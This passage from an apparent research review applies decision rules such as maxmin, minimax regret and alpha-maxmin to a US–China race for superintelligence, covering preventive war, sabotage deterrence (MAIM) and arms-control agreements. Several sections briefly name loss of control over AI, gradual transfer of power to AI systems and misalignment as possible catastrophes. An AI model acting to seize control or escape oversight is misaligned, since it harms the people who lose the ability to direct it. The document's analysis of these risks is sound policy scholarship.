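Bas and Coe model the same danger for nuclear programmes. One state may be developing a bomb while another watches imperfectly and waits to attack until the bomb seems imminent. Chance determines when the programme advances and when the watcher finds out, so the model produces bombs that take the watcher by surprise, crises over suspected progress and mistaken preventive wars. Bas and Coe find that the actual progress of programmes and intelligence estimates of that progress together explain most dealings between states seeking a bomb and their potential attackers. They also find that better monitoring may encourage proliferation, which is a problem for anyone who relies on verification. One plausible reason is that a watcher who trusts its intelligence can wait longer before attacking, which makes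 it less dangerous to start a programme. Monitoring AI development might likewise persuade a laggard not to strike while making it safer for a leader to approach the limit.

Uncertainty about future power can also make war less likely. In most models of commitment problems, states know how power will shift. In *Peaceful Uncertainty*, Bas and Schub instead assume that states estimate future shifts from their own and their adversaries' past and present capabilities. A state that suddenly gains an advantage can't be sure the advantage will fade, so it has less reason to use it immediately. Commitment problems still cause some wars in this model, but fewer than standard models predict. Tests on historical power shifts and interstate wars support this result.

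These findings are compatible. Debs and Monteiro study a state that cannot see whether its rival is arming, while Bas and Schub study states that cannot foresee how long an advantage will last. An AI race involves both kinds of uncertainty. Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the Perry World House and RAND volume, thinks that the murky period before AGI is the most dangerous one, and that a faster and more transparent race might be safer. In the same volume, Miles Brundage objects that speed itself is dangerous, because hurried developers cut corners on safety and security. A faster race would shorten the murky period only if it were also more transparent, and competitors have good reasons to be secretive.

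All these models describe risk rather than ambiguity. The states may not know whether a rival is arming or who would win, but they know the relevant probabilities or can form a single estimate of them. In Powell's main model, both sides even agree on the odds of victory. If a declining state used maxmin instead, it would judge an attack by its lowest chance of winning now, and waiting by its lowest chance of winning later. Powell's condition would then depend on the difference between those two lowest chances.

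Suppose that war destroys a fifth of the prize, and that the declining state's best estimates of its chance of winning are 0.5 now and 0.2 later. The fall of 0.3 is above the threshold of 0.25, so an expected utility maximiser attacks. If the chance lies between 0.4 and 0.6 now and between 0 and 0.4 later, the floor falls by 0.4 and the maxmin chooser has an even stronger reason to attack. If it lies between 0.2 and 0.8 now and between 0.1 and 0.3 later, the floor falls by only 0.1 and the maxmin chooser waits. The best estimates are the same in both cases. Ambiguity about a war today encourages peace, and ambiguity about the future balance encourages war. (This assumes that both sides will know the new balance by the time they bargain over it.)

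### Promising not to use a decisive advantage

The leader in an AI race could try to remove the motive for an attack by promising not to threaten its rivals' survival. *Demonstrating Restraint* examines how the United States might do this and finds two difficulties. The first, which is Powell's, is that a penalty large enough to hold a government to its promise today may be trivial to a government with overwhelming power. The second is that governments change, so a rival might believe that today's leaders mean well and still doubt that their successors will, or that anyone's good intentions would survive so much power.

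Public promises are weak for similar reasons. They work if breaking them has serious consequences, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary when the country gained by it. An aggressive government could also make the same promises as a restrained one and break them later. The paper therefore considers what it calls foreclosure guarantees, actions after which the United States would find it very hard or impossible to overwhelm its rivals even if it wanted to. In the terms used above, these directly improve the rival's worst case, while promises only improve its opinion of the leader. The paper regards the most effective mechanisms as particularly speculative, since some depend on technologies that nobody has built.

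The paper is more hopeful about rivals who are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, or whether it would use it. If a rival gives each of these a probability of 0.5, conditional on the ones before, the chance of disaster is only one in eight, and modest reassurance might be enough. But if each probability could be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8, an ambiguity-averse rival using maxmin would focus on the worst case, where the chance of disaster is about one half. Such a rival may be harder to reassure than an expected utility maximiser with the same doubts, unless the reassurance lowers the top of each range.

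### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang take the opposite approach and propose to deter racing by threatening sabotage. They expect no superpower to let a rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance, and they want to make the threat of sabotage a source of stability. The sabotage could range from covert interference with training runs to physical attacks on data centres. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Their strategy also includes staying competitive and keeping advanced chips from spreading. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja defend MAIM against critics and argue that, with the right stabilising measures, states can turn the impulse towards sabotage into deterrence.

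The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into three claims that are easier to judge. The claims are that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, that it will therefore threaten or carry out sabotage, and that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Each claim depends on what a government believes about unknown odds, and the last also depends on who is more cautious. If China is the maxmin laggard of the earlier example, its threat is believable as long as its lowest estimate of the odds of success remains high.

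Critics concentrate on that estimate. Mazarr (2026), in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about the rival's progress would seldom be good enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious threshold for when to attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) similarly argues that MAIM relies on states observing one another's progress, which is harder than its proponents admit. A leader that expects sabotage also has a reason to conceal its work.

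The idea of enforcing limits by attack is older than MAIM. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an earlier proposal for an international agreement whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. That proposal assumed that outsiders could detect dangerous progress and stop it in time. MAIM relies on much the same assumption but has no agreement on where the limit lies.

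Mazarr's most interesting objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Nuclear peace rested on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, so neither gained by attacking first, whereas MAIM rests on the ability to attack first. Mazarr fears that two sides watching each other for an undefined danger sign would be quick to attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) counts deterrence among the promising alternatives to a race, but predicts that it would slow AI development rather than stop it permanently. It also warns that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, the threat would depend entirely on missiles.

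Mazarr would rather have states improve their intelligence gathering, keep up in AI, promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and above all disperse and harden their infrastructure. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience, to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes. This is close to maxmin reasoning, since resilience improves the worst case and doesn't require an estimate of how likely that case is.

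Resilience reduces the temptation to strike. In the laggard's example, hardening the leader's data centres might lower the strike's floor from 0.7 to 0.5, and the laggard would then settle. But if the leader keeps its word because it fears a strike, hardening also weakens the settlement. If the lowest k falls from 0.4 to 0.2 as a result, settling scores 30 and striking scores 32.5, so the laggard strikes. Advocates of resilience therefore need some other way to enforce an agreement, while advocates of MAIM need data centres to remain vulnerable, even though a government that fears attack has reason to harden them.

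Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider three scenarios and judge the probability of a preventive war over AI to be low in absolute terms. They think the leader is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than a laggard is to attack to prevent one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds two reasons a strike may be unlikely. It might not be able to eliminate a rival's programme, and policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. The second reason is weakening as governments negotiate over the subject. These are all judgements rather than measured frequencies, though experimenters have begun to study preventive attack in the laboratory.

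### Attackers, victims and unseen third parties

The laggard's example has only two parties, but a government that strikes its main rival may not know who else is building advanced AI, or who would come to the rival's aid. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) analyses this problem in general form. It starts from the Dark Forest argument, named after a novel by Liu Cixin, that a civilisation which detects another should strike it at once. Dam examined sixteen treatments of the choice and found that ten assume a complete list of players. In Dam's own model, no agent knows that the list is complete. Some agents may be hostile, valuing the harm they do to others and not their own survival, and no agent can be sure whether another is hostile. The results below are for an agent that wants to survive as long as possible.

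In the main example, an agent faces a known aggressor that will attack in every step after the first. Each attack has a 0.99 chance of destroying the agent, and a strike by the agent has a 0.9 chance of destroying the aggressor. The agent has a 0.9 chance of surviving any step in which nobody attacks it. With only these two players, striking is far better than doing nothing. Over three steps, the expected number of steps the agent survives to begin is 2.63 if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing.

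An unseen third party could reverse it by attacking an agent that strikes and helping one that does not. Dam proves that striking remains better under every possible belief about third parties only if the chance that one of them acts is at most

m / (m + a(n − 1))

where m is the advantage of striking when no third party acts, a is the chance of surviving a quiet step, and n is the number of steps after the first. Here m is 0.722, a is 0.9 and n is 2, so the threshold is 0.445. It falls to 0.398 when n is 6 and to 0.039 when n is 200. Without further assumptions it is below one half for every course of action, including cooperation. The threshold rises if third parties are slow to respond. When n is 6 and none can react before the fifth later step, it is 0.768.

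So a case for striking first that considers only the rival fails if there is an even chance that an unseen party will act. Dam notes that this does not favour any course of action, since the same reasoning undermines an equally narrow case for restraint. Dam also notes that the calculation treats the agent's belief as a mixture, with some weight on the two-player picture and the rest on an arbitrary prior. All such mixtures form a set of priors, and the theorem gives the conditions under which every prior in the set favours the same choice.

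Maxmin expected utility instead ranks each option by its lowest expected utility across that set. The worst thing an unseen agent can do is attack at the first opportunity, which leaves about 1.9 expected steps whether or not the chooser has struck. With an even chance of third parties acting, striking scores about 2.27 and doing nothing about 1.90, so the maxmin chooser still strikes. It would do so at any chance short of certainty, because the danger from third parties is equally bad for both options. Restraint looks especially poor in this example because the aggressor is certain to attack. A laggard in an AI race does not know that the leader will attack, so its score for restraint depends on the worst it is prepared to believe about the leader.

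## When every option could end in catastrophe: worst cases and least regret

In the examples so far, the worst that could happen to a party that settled was to end up subordinate to a rival that cheated. But an agreement might also fail to prevent a catastrophe, or might cause a different one. If every option could end in catastrophe, it is no longer clear what avoiding the worst case requires.

### What could go wrong on each side

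Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue against racing from assumptions that advocates of racing share. They assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and care above all about survival. A system that could cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent threatens that rival's survival, so the rival has a reason to attack before the system is finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three reasons the rival might not attack. It might not grasp what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing, and nobody would need to race against it. The leader might hide its project, but it would have to hide the energy use, the supply chains and the movements of researchers. Or the rival might expect to win the race, but that requires a race so close that neither side can spare anything for safety.

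The same assumptions make losing control both worse and more likely. An AI that could defeat every army could also destroy the state that built it. A lead is decisive only if AI improves faster than rivals can copy it, and such fast improvement leaves little time to develop ways to control it. Even an obedient superintelligence would give the few people directing it the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, so an American victory might end American democracy, which it was supposed to protect.

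*Against racing to AGI* adds that learning to control AI would deal with only one of five possible catastrophes, which it defines as events that kill at least 100 million people or are comparably bad. The other four are misuse of an obedient AI, preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in general collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that each do what their users want. These rest on different assumptions, so someone who rejects one still has to answer the others. Racing also makes safety research less useful. Much of that research tests whether systems are dangerous, and a developer that can't risk stopping gains little from learning that its system is.

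Officials might know all this and race anyway. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which repeats Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's comparison with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red," people who think this way might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. In the running example, they would consider subordination worse than catastrophe.

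Settling has its own dangers, beginning with secret cheating. Katzke and Futerman are fairly optimistic about catching it, since they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI. Vaynman and Volpe, who put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, think nearly the opposite. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* questions whether states would accept the necessary monitoring, and predicts that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. In that case, somebody else could cause the disaster even if all the parties had kept an agreement for years. Slow, joint development would not be entirely safe either, because, as *Against racing to AGI* points out, dangerous misalignment may appear long after the first AGI.

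An authority strong enough to prevent all this would itself be frightening. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that enforcement would have to be very strong and might have to respond to quite small violations, and some writers would put all advanced AI research into one international monopoly. Katzke and Futerman's argument about concentrated power seems to apply at least as strongly to such a monopoly, because its directors would have a decisive advantage over everyone else, with no rival state left to oppose them.

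Fears of war and loss of control are better founded than the fear of world tyranny. The first two follow from things that advocates of racing already believe, whereas a world tyranny would first require governments to create a global authority, and in 2026 they could barely agree on a channel for reporting incidents. But a decision rule that ignores probabilities gives this difference no weight.

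### Two options with the same worst outcome

If racing and settling can both end in extinction, each has a worst outcome worth 0, and outcome maximin ranks them equally. It would do so even if extinction had a 50% chance under one option and a one-in-a-million chance under the other.

In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will go ahead and either lose control or gain a decisive advantage. A state concerned only with its own survival regards extinction and subjection to an adversary as equally bad, so it prefers the 10 per cent chance and builds the system. Outcome maximin does not favour either option, because both could lead to the worst outcome.

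The answer changes if extinction is much worse than subjection. Suppose China, like the United States, would lose control one time in ten. Holding back then carries a 2 per cent chance of extinction and an 18 per cent chance of subjection, while going ahead carries a 10 per cent chance of extinction. If only these losses count, holding back is better whenever extinction is more than 2.25 times as bad as subjection. The physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere, said it was better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the end of mankind. Katzke and Futerman do not rely on this view, since they think even selfish states have enough reason to cooperate.

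One way to break a tie is leximin (lexicographic maximin), which compares the second-worst outcomes if the worst are equal, then the third-worst, and so on. A race can bring 0, 20 or 100, and a settlement that might fail in either way can bring 0, 20 or 70. The two lowest outcomes are the same for both options, so leximin ranks racing higher because its best outcome is better, which is odd for a rule meant to be cautious.

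If leximin compares states instead of outcomes, its ranking can depend on how an analyst divides the states, even when nothing about the world changes. Suppose racing leads to catastrophe in one listed state and settling does in another. If the analyst splits the failed settlement into "a hidden project" and "disaster despite full compliance", settling has two catastrophic states to racing's one, and leximin favours racing. Splitting the failed race into "war" and "loss of control" instead makes leximin favour settling.

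Maxmin expected utility does better because it uses probabilities. Let c be the chance that racing ends in catastrophe. The race is then worth

(1 − c)(20 + 80p).

If c may be as high as 0.2 and p as low as 0.5, the race is worth 0.8 × 60 = 48 in the worst case. Suppose everybody keeps the settlement but it may still end in catastrophe, with probability d, so that settling is worth 70(1 − d). If d is at most 0.30, settling is worth 49 in the worst case and the maxmin chooser settles. If d could be as high as 0.35, that falls to 45.5 and the maxmin chooser races. The choice changes when the upper limit on d is about 0.31, and it is hard to imagine evidence that could show whether the true upper limit is above or below this.

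Both of these limits are higher than the race's limit of 0.2. A maxmin chooser who thought an agreement was no more likely than a race to end in catastrophe would settle, provided the parties were certain to keep it. The case for racing therefore depends on the possibility that an agreement would be considerably more dangerous than a race, perhaps because it would slow the careful developers while a reckless one carried on in secret. Few people would give this as their best estimate, but a maxmin chooser only has to be unable to rule it out.

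The score of 48 also combines the lowest chance of winning with the highest chance of catastrophe, and these may not occur together. A party whose laboratories skip safety tests is probably more likely both to finish first and to lose control. Suppose a government does not know how its laboratories will behave and considers two cases, a reckless one with p = 0.9 and c = 0.2 and a careful one with p = 0.5 and c = 0.05. The race is worth 73.6 in the reckless case and 57 in the careful one. Its score is the lower of the two, 57, so settling is better only if d is below about 0.19.

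The value assigned to catastrophe matters too. *Against racing to AGI* remarks in a footnote that extinction may be substantially worse than a rival's dominance. If catastrophe is worth −1,000, the original race scores −152 and a settlement with d up to 0.30 scores −251, so the maxmin chooser now races. The turning point for d falls to about 0.21. As catastrophe gets worse, the turning point approaches 0.2, and the prize and the share matter less. For someone who thinks extinction is incomparably bad, the choice depends on which option has the lower maximum chance of extinction.

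Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, help explain why such limits are so hard to establish. Their main subject is missing data. Suppose researchers want the average of some outcome that lies between 0 and 1, and they observe it for 70 per cent of a population, with an average of 0.4. The missing 30 per cent could average anything from 0 to 1, so the average for everyone lies between 0.28 and 0.58. A larger survey with the same gaps would not narrow this range. To narrow it, researchers would need a different kind of data or an assumption about the missing people.

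Nobody has observed a race to superintelligence or a settlement of one, so the same reasoning leaves the chance of catastrophe anywhere between 0 and 1. Any narrower range comes from assumptions. If a government makes none, its set of priors includes a probability of 1 for catastrophe under both options, and the options tie again. Dominitz and Manski doubt that current machine-learning systems will be better than people at finding credible assumptions for problems of this kind. They may be wrong, but even a far better forecaster could not observe what would have happened under the option not taken.

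### When to reason from the worst case

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner accepts maximin only under conditions he adapts from John Rawls. It applies when decision makers have no reliable probabilities, when they care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and when the options it rejects could have unacceptable outcomes. Gardiner adds that these outcomes must be realistic, so that nobody can block a policy by inventing a disaster.

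A guaranteed share of 70 from a settlement fits these conditions quite well, since winning a race would add only 30. But if the settlement could also end in extinction, the guaranteed minimum is 0, and everybody cares about gains above that. So the conditions no longer support maximin when both options have the same worst case.

A defender of settling could reply that only the catastrophes of racing are realistic. This may well be right about the world tyranny, but the dispute then becomes what counts as realistic. Dominitz and Manski face the same difficulty. They want decision makers to list the possible states without claiming knowledge they lack ("incredible certitude") or discarding knowledge they have ("nihilism"), but they admit that asking for a realistic list only replaces one vague term with another. They also say that decision theory does not make expected utility, maximin or minimax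 regret more intelligent than the others. In their view, intelligence lies in drawing up the list, and the recommended action can change greatly with what is on it.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid everything, because precautions have risks too. The choice between racing and settling illustrates this. Sunstein still accepts using maximin against catastrophe when the probabilities are unknown, one option's worst case is much worse than the others', and avoiding it doesn't require giving up too much. If racing risks extinction and settling risks only subordination, a government that thinks extinction far worse can use this argument. In the running example, the gap between extinction and subordination is 20, less than the 30 that a likely winner would give up, so the argument is weak. If both options risk extinction, the argument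 doesn't apply, and the government needs another way to choose.

### Minimax regret

Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951. Dominitz and Manski recount that the proposal came in a review of Wald's book, in which Savage objected to the pessimism of considering only the worst states. If w(c, s) is the value of action c in state s, the rule is to choose the c that minimises

max over s of [ max over d of w(d, s) − w(c, s) ].

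The quantity in square brackets is the regret of c in state s. A government using this rule still has to list the states, but it doesn't need to assign them probabilities.

Suppose there are four states. In the last of them, the rival would cheat on a settlement but would have lost a race.

| | Government would win a race | Government would lose a race | Race ends in catastrophe | Rival cheats but would lose a race |
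|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of racing | 100 | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| Value of settling | 70 | 70 | 70 | 20 |
| Regret of racing | 0 | 50 | 70 | 0 |
| Regret of settling | 30 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

Outcome maximin favours settling, because the worst outcome is 20 if the government settles and 0 if it races. Minimax regret favours racing, because the largest regret is 70 for racing and 80 for settling. The regret of 80 arises when the government settles with a rival that cheats and that it could have beaten by racing.

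The preference for racing is fragile. If catastrophe were worth less than −10, the largest regret of racing would exceed 80 and the rule would favour settling. Most people who worry about extinction would value catastrophe far lower. The government would also settle if the damage from betrayal were limited, so that a cheating rival left it with more than 30.

Minimax regret does not generally favour racing either. Katzke and Futerman describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does but to race if the other races. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves its rival with 0. If one treats the rival's decision as the unknown, outcome maximin favours racing, because its worst result is 1 and the worst result of restraint is 0. Minimax regret favours restraint,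 because holding back loses at most 1 compared with the better choice, while racing loses 8 if the rival holds back.

*Against racing to AGI* starts with the payoffs that advocates of racing seem to have in mind: 4 for racing alone, 3 if nobody races, 2 if both race, and 0 for holding back while the rival races. It then lowers the payoff for both racing to 1 because a race could be catastrophic, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because finishing first may not bring dominance. The paper concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only of strict dominance. Racing now has the same payoff as restraint if the rival holds back and a higher one if the rival races, so both outcome maximin and minimax regret still favour it.

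The paper's argument depends on two points that the table leaves out. If extinction is much worse than losing, a mutual race might be worth less than 0, and both rules would then favour restraint. Holding back may also make the rival less likely to race. If so, applying either rule to a table like this one wrongly treats the rival's decision as fixed but unknown.

One clear advantage of regret is that it can still separate two options when their worst outcomes are the same. Suppose there is a fifth state, in which catastrophe follows whatever the government does. Racing and settling then both have a worst outcome of 0, so outcome maximin cannot choose between them. Each option has a regret of 0 in the new state, because nothing better was available, so the largest regrets remain 70 and 80. It seems right that a disaster nobody could have prevented should not affect the choice.

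Minimax regret is less clearly helpful when each option could cause a catastrophe that the other would have avoided. Suppose again that catastrophe is worth −1,000. The largest regret of racing is then 1,070. Suppose also that in one possible state a settlement ends in catastrophe but a race would have brought dominance. Settling has a regret of 1,100 in that state, so minimax regret favours racing by 30. If the race would have brought only subordination, the regret of settling is 1,020, and the rule favours settling. The government therefore gets an answer, but it depends on who would have won a race in a world where the settlement failed.

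Regret can also be combined with a set of priors. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) discusses a rule that calculates each option's expected regret under every prior and picks the option whose highest figure is lowest. In the simplest case of the running example, with a certain share and p between 0.5 and 0.9, the expected regret of racing is 50(1 − p), at most 25, and the expected regret of settling is 30p, at most 27. This rule therefore favours racing, whereas maxmin expected utility favours settling. The rule also depends on both ends of the range. If the upper limit of p fell from 0.9 to 0.8, the highest figure for settling would fall to 24 and the government would settle, while the maxmin choice would not be affected.

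### An option that nobody would take

Because regret compares each option with the best one available, adding a new option can change the regret of the others. Suppose an adviser to the government in the four-state example proposes abandoning everything else to build defences against runaway AI. In the state where a race would have ended in catastrophe, this plan leaves the government supreme, an outcome worth 100. In the other three states it ruins the government, an outcome worth 0.

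The best result in the catastrophe state rises from 70 to 100, so the regret of racing there rises from 70 to 100 and the regret of settling rises from 0 to 30. The largest regrets are now 100 for racing, 80 for settling and 100 for the new option. A government that was about to race now settles, although it does not intend to build the defences and has learned nothing new about racing or settling.

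Removing an option can have similar effects. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) describes a player who is indifferent between three of her four actions. When one of those three becomes unavailable, she prefers one of the remaining two to the other. This never happens under maxmin expected utility, because each option's score depends only on that option.

*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that any decision that is best in at least one scenario can become the minimax regret choice if somebody adds an option with suitably chosen costs. The added option would do extremely well in that scenario and badly elsewhere, so that the regret in that scenario outweighs the regret in all the others. *Maximin Safety* (2015) notes, however, that an option dominated by another cannot change the ranking, so an adviser can't alter the choice by adding a plainly inferior decoy.

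Adding the strike from the laggard's example to the list is harmless for a similar reason. Even a successful strike is not the best option in any of the four states, so the regrets of the other options stay the same. The government would not choose the strike either, since a failed one could yield 90 less than dominance.

The fixed scale also limits what an adviser could achieve by adding options. No outcome is worth more than dominance, and racing already brings dominance in both states where settling does worse. New options can therefore add regret only where racing would bring defeat or catastrophe, so they can push the government towards settling but not towards racing. A hawkish adviser could still fairly complain that the other side had won the argument with a proposal nobody meant to carry out.

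### What each rule gives up

Changing minimax regret so that irrelevant options no longer affect it would mean giving up something else. The mathematician John Milnor gave axioms for outcome maximin and minimax regret in 1954, and *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) developed a later version. The two rules share several axioms. Two of these express complete ignorance by requiring that the ranking stay the same when states are relabelled and when the same state is listed twice. The second requirement rules out the state-by-state version of leximin, whose result changed when an analyst split a state in two.

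Outcome maximin and minimax regret differ on two further axioms. One is independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding an option never change how two others rank. Outcome maximin satisfies it fully, while minimax regret satisfies it only when the new option is not the sole best option in any state.

The other is the full independence axiom, which Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened to certainty independence. Minimax regret satisfies the full axiom, but outcome maximin satisfies only the weaker one. Adding the same risk to both options can therefore reverse maximin's ranking if the result of that risk differs from state to state. Suppose there is an even chance that an election will put the decision in other hands, and that the result will then be worth 0 if the rival is a cheat and 100 otherwise, whatever the present government has chosen. Racing is now worth 100, 60, 50 and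 50, in the order of the table, and settling is worth 85, 85, 85 and 10. Outcome maximin now favours racing instead of settling, although the election has no bearing on the merits of either. The election halves every regret, so minimax regret still favours racing.

Giving every state an equal probability would satisfy both axioms, but the choice would still depend on how somebody divides the states.

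Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, defines ambiguity by menu dependence, so people reveal that they perceive ambiguity when irrelevant options affect their choices. This fits the theory, because someone with a single prior who minimises expected regret makes the same choices as an expected utility maximiser, and added options don't change how they choose among the existing ones. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) builds on Stoye's axioms and restores independence of irrelevant alternatives for a limited class of options. However, defining ambiguity this way doesn't justify menu dependence, since a government that chose differently after hearing about an option it had already rejected might simply be confused.

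Puppe and Schlag also found that the usual axioms for maximin do not always require a decision-maker to consider the worst state. Suppose one option pays 0 in a recession and 20 in a boom, while another pays 1 and 10. Maximin favours the second. But if every possible payoff in a recession is lower than every possible payoff in a boom, a firm can ignore the recession, choose the first option, and still satisfy all of Milnor's axioms. Likewise, a government might disregard states in which AI will destroy everyone whatever the government does, and apply maximin to the states in which survival is certain. That would be a principled way to break some ties, but it does not help when the government's choice determines whether people survive.

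### Lessons from climate policy

Climate economists have more experience than anyone in AI policy with applying these rules to a possible catastrophe. They use models that combine the economy with the climate, and they disagree about both parts. Cai's review *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes maximising the lowest welfare across models as often too conservative, and minimising the largest regret as less so. The review lists applications of minimax regret to emissions targets, energy technology and agricultural research.

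*Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad, 2022) combines six climate models with seven discount rates, from 1 to 7 per cent a year, to give 42 possible states. The discount rate determines how much less a cost counts if it falls in the future. The paper compares 43 policies, which are the optimal policy for each state and a policy of doing nothing. The policy with the smallest maximum regret used a discount rate of 2 per cent, near the low end, and kept warming below 2°C for most of the cost and damage values tried. Part of the uncertainty is moral, since people disagree about how much to care about future generations. Governments similarly disagree about how bad subordination would be, and they could list several values for it instead of settling on one.

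In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) found the best policy for each of 100 model structures. The minimax regret policy ends net carbon emissions by 2050, nearly thirty years earlier than the policy that maximises expected welfare with every model weighted equally. Under the minimax regret policy, peak warming averaged 2.2°C and did not exceed 2.6°C in any modelled future, while across all the policies it reached as much as 5°C.

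The regret rule favours caution here because emitting too much causes far more regret than emitting too little. A policy that emitted about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much had about four times the average regret, and about fifteen times the maximum regret, of one that emitted the same amount too little. The result does not depend only on the most extreme case, because when Rennels and colleagues minimised average regret instead, the resulting policy was almost the same until 2050.

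A race for AI would have the same structure if only racing could lead to extinction. The regret of racing would then be enormous and that of settling modest, so a government would settle under almost any reasonable list of states. If settling might lead to extinction too, the two mistakes are about equally bad, and the climate results don't help a government choose between racing and settling.

Menu dependence is also less of a problem for the climate modellers. They compare each policy with the best one the model allows in each state of the world, so adding another emissions path to the list cannot raise the standard. Only a new kind of option, such as a technology the models had left out, could do that. Nobody can calculate the best AI policy for each possible future, so a government that used minimax regret to decide whether to race would have to measure regret against the best option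 its advisers had thought of.

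## Rules between expected utility and the worst case

In the running example, settling gives the favourite a certain share worth 70. The race scores 76 under expected utility, so the favourite races, but only 60 under maxmin, so it settles. Most people would probably want a rule somewhere in between, and economists have proposed several. Each has a parameter for the degree of caution, and at some value of it the favourite switches from racing to settling.

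### Weighting the worst odds against the best

The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested rating an option by a weighted average of its worst and best outcomes, where the weight α on the worst measures pessimism. A race then scores 20α + 100(1 − α), or 100 − 80α, and the government settles if α is above 0.375. This version doesn't use probabilities. Etner, Jeleva and Tallon (2009), in *Decision theory under uncertainty*, cite a result that supports using it under complete ignorance, when the chooser has no idea which events are more likely.

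Alpha-maxmin expected utility applies the same idea to a set of priors C:

V(f) = α min { E_P[u(f)] : P in C } + (1 − α) max { E_P[u(f)] : P in C }

With α = 1 this is maxmin expected utility, and with α = 0 the chooser uses the most favourable prior. For p between 0.5 and 0.9, the race is worth between 60 and 92, so its score is 60α + 92(1 − α) = 92 − 32α. This equals 70, the value of settling, when α is 22/32, or about 0.69. A government with a lower α will race.

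With an even weighting (α = 0.5), the race is worth 76. This matches expected utility only because the single estimate of 0.7 is the midpoint of the range. Etner and colleagues warn that α = 0.5 has no particular meaning. If the single estimate were 0.6 with the same range, an expected utility maximiser would value the race at 68 and settle, while a chooser with α = 0.5 would still value it at 76 and race.

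The rule also has a weaker foundation than maxmin. Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2002), in *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude*, outlined axioms for it, but Machina and Siniscalchi report a later proof that the axioms can hold only when α is 0 or 1. Other axioms allow intermediate values for an experiment that repeats indefinitely, but a race for advanced AI will not repeat indefinitely. *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (2024) also allows an intermediate weight, by letting the priors the chooser fears differ from the priors it hopes for.

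### Doubting the single estimate

A government might instead start from its best estimate and ask how far to trust it. In the contamination model, it gives a weight of 1 − e to the estimate and e to the possibility that the estimate is worthless and anything could happen. If p could be anything, the worst case is certain defeat, worth 20. The race therefore scores

76(1 − e) + 20e = 76 − 56e

which falls to 70 when e is 6/56, or about 0.11. A government that is 90 per cent confident in its estimate would race, and one that is 85 per cent confident would settle. If a worthless estimate could also mean catastrophe, worth 0, the switch would come at about 0.08.

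Ellsberg proposed a milder rule in 1961, which Machina and Siniscalchi describe. The chooser mixes the best estimate with the worst of the distributions that still seem reasonable, rather than the worst imaginable. If the reasonable values of p run from 0.5 to 0.9, the race scores 76(1 − e) + 60e, and the government settles only if e is above 0.375. The amount of doubt needed to justify settling more than triples, solely because the government considers only reasonable values of p.

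Contamination favours settling here because it lowers the score for racing but not the score for settling. Suppose the government's best estimate is that its rival will certainly keep the agreement, but it doubts this estimate as much as it doubts its chance of winning the race. If the agreement fails, the government ends up subordinate, just as it would if it lost the race, so settling scores 70 − 50e. Racing then scores higher for every e below 1. When two options have the same worst outcome and are doubted equally, contamination multiplies each option's expected margin over that outcome by 1 − e, so the government ranks them as an expected utility maximiser would. The rule therefore favours settling here only if the government trusts the treaty more than its own forecast of the race.

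### Disagreement between forecasts

Suppose that one group of analysts puts the chance of winning at 0.5, another puts it at 0.9, and the government thinks each group equally likely to be right. An expected utility maximiser averages the two forecasts and values the race at 76. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, discuss a similar case, a manager whose experts disagree about a venture. In their model the chooser works out the expected utility under each forecast, transforms each result with a function φ, and then averages:

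V(f) = Σ μ(P) φ(E_P[u(f)])

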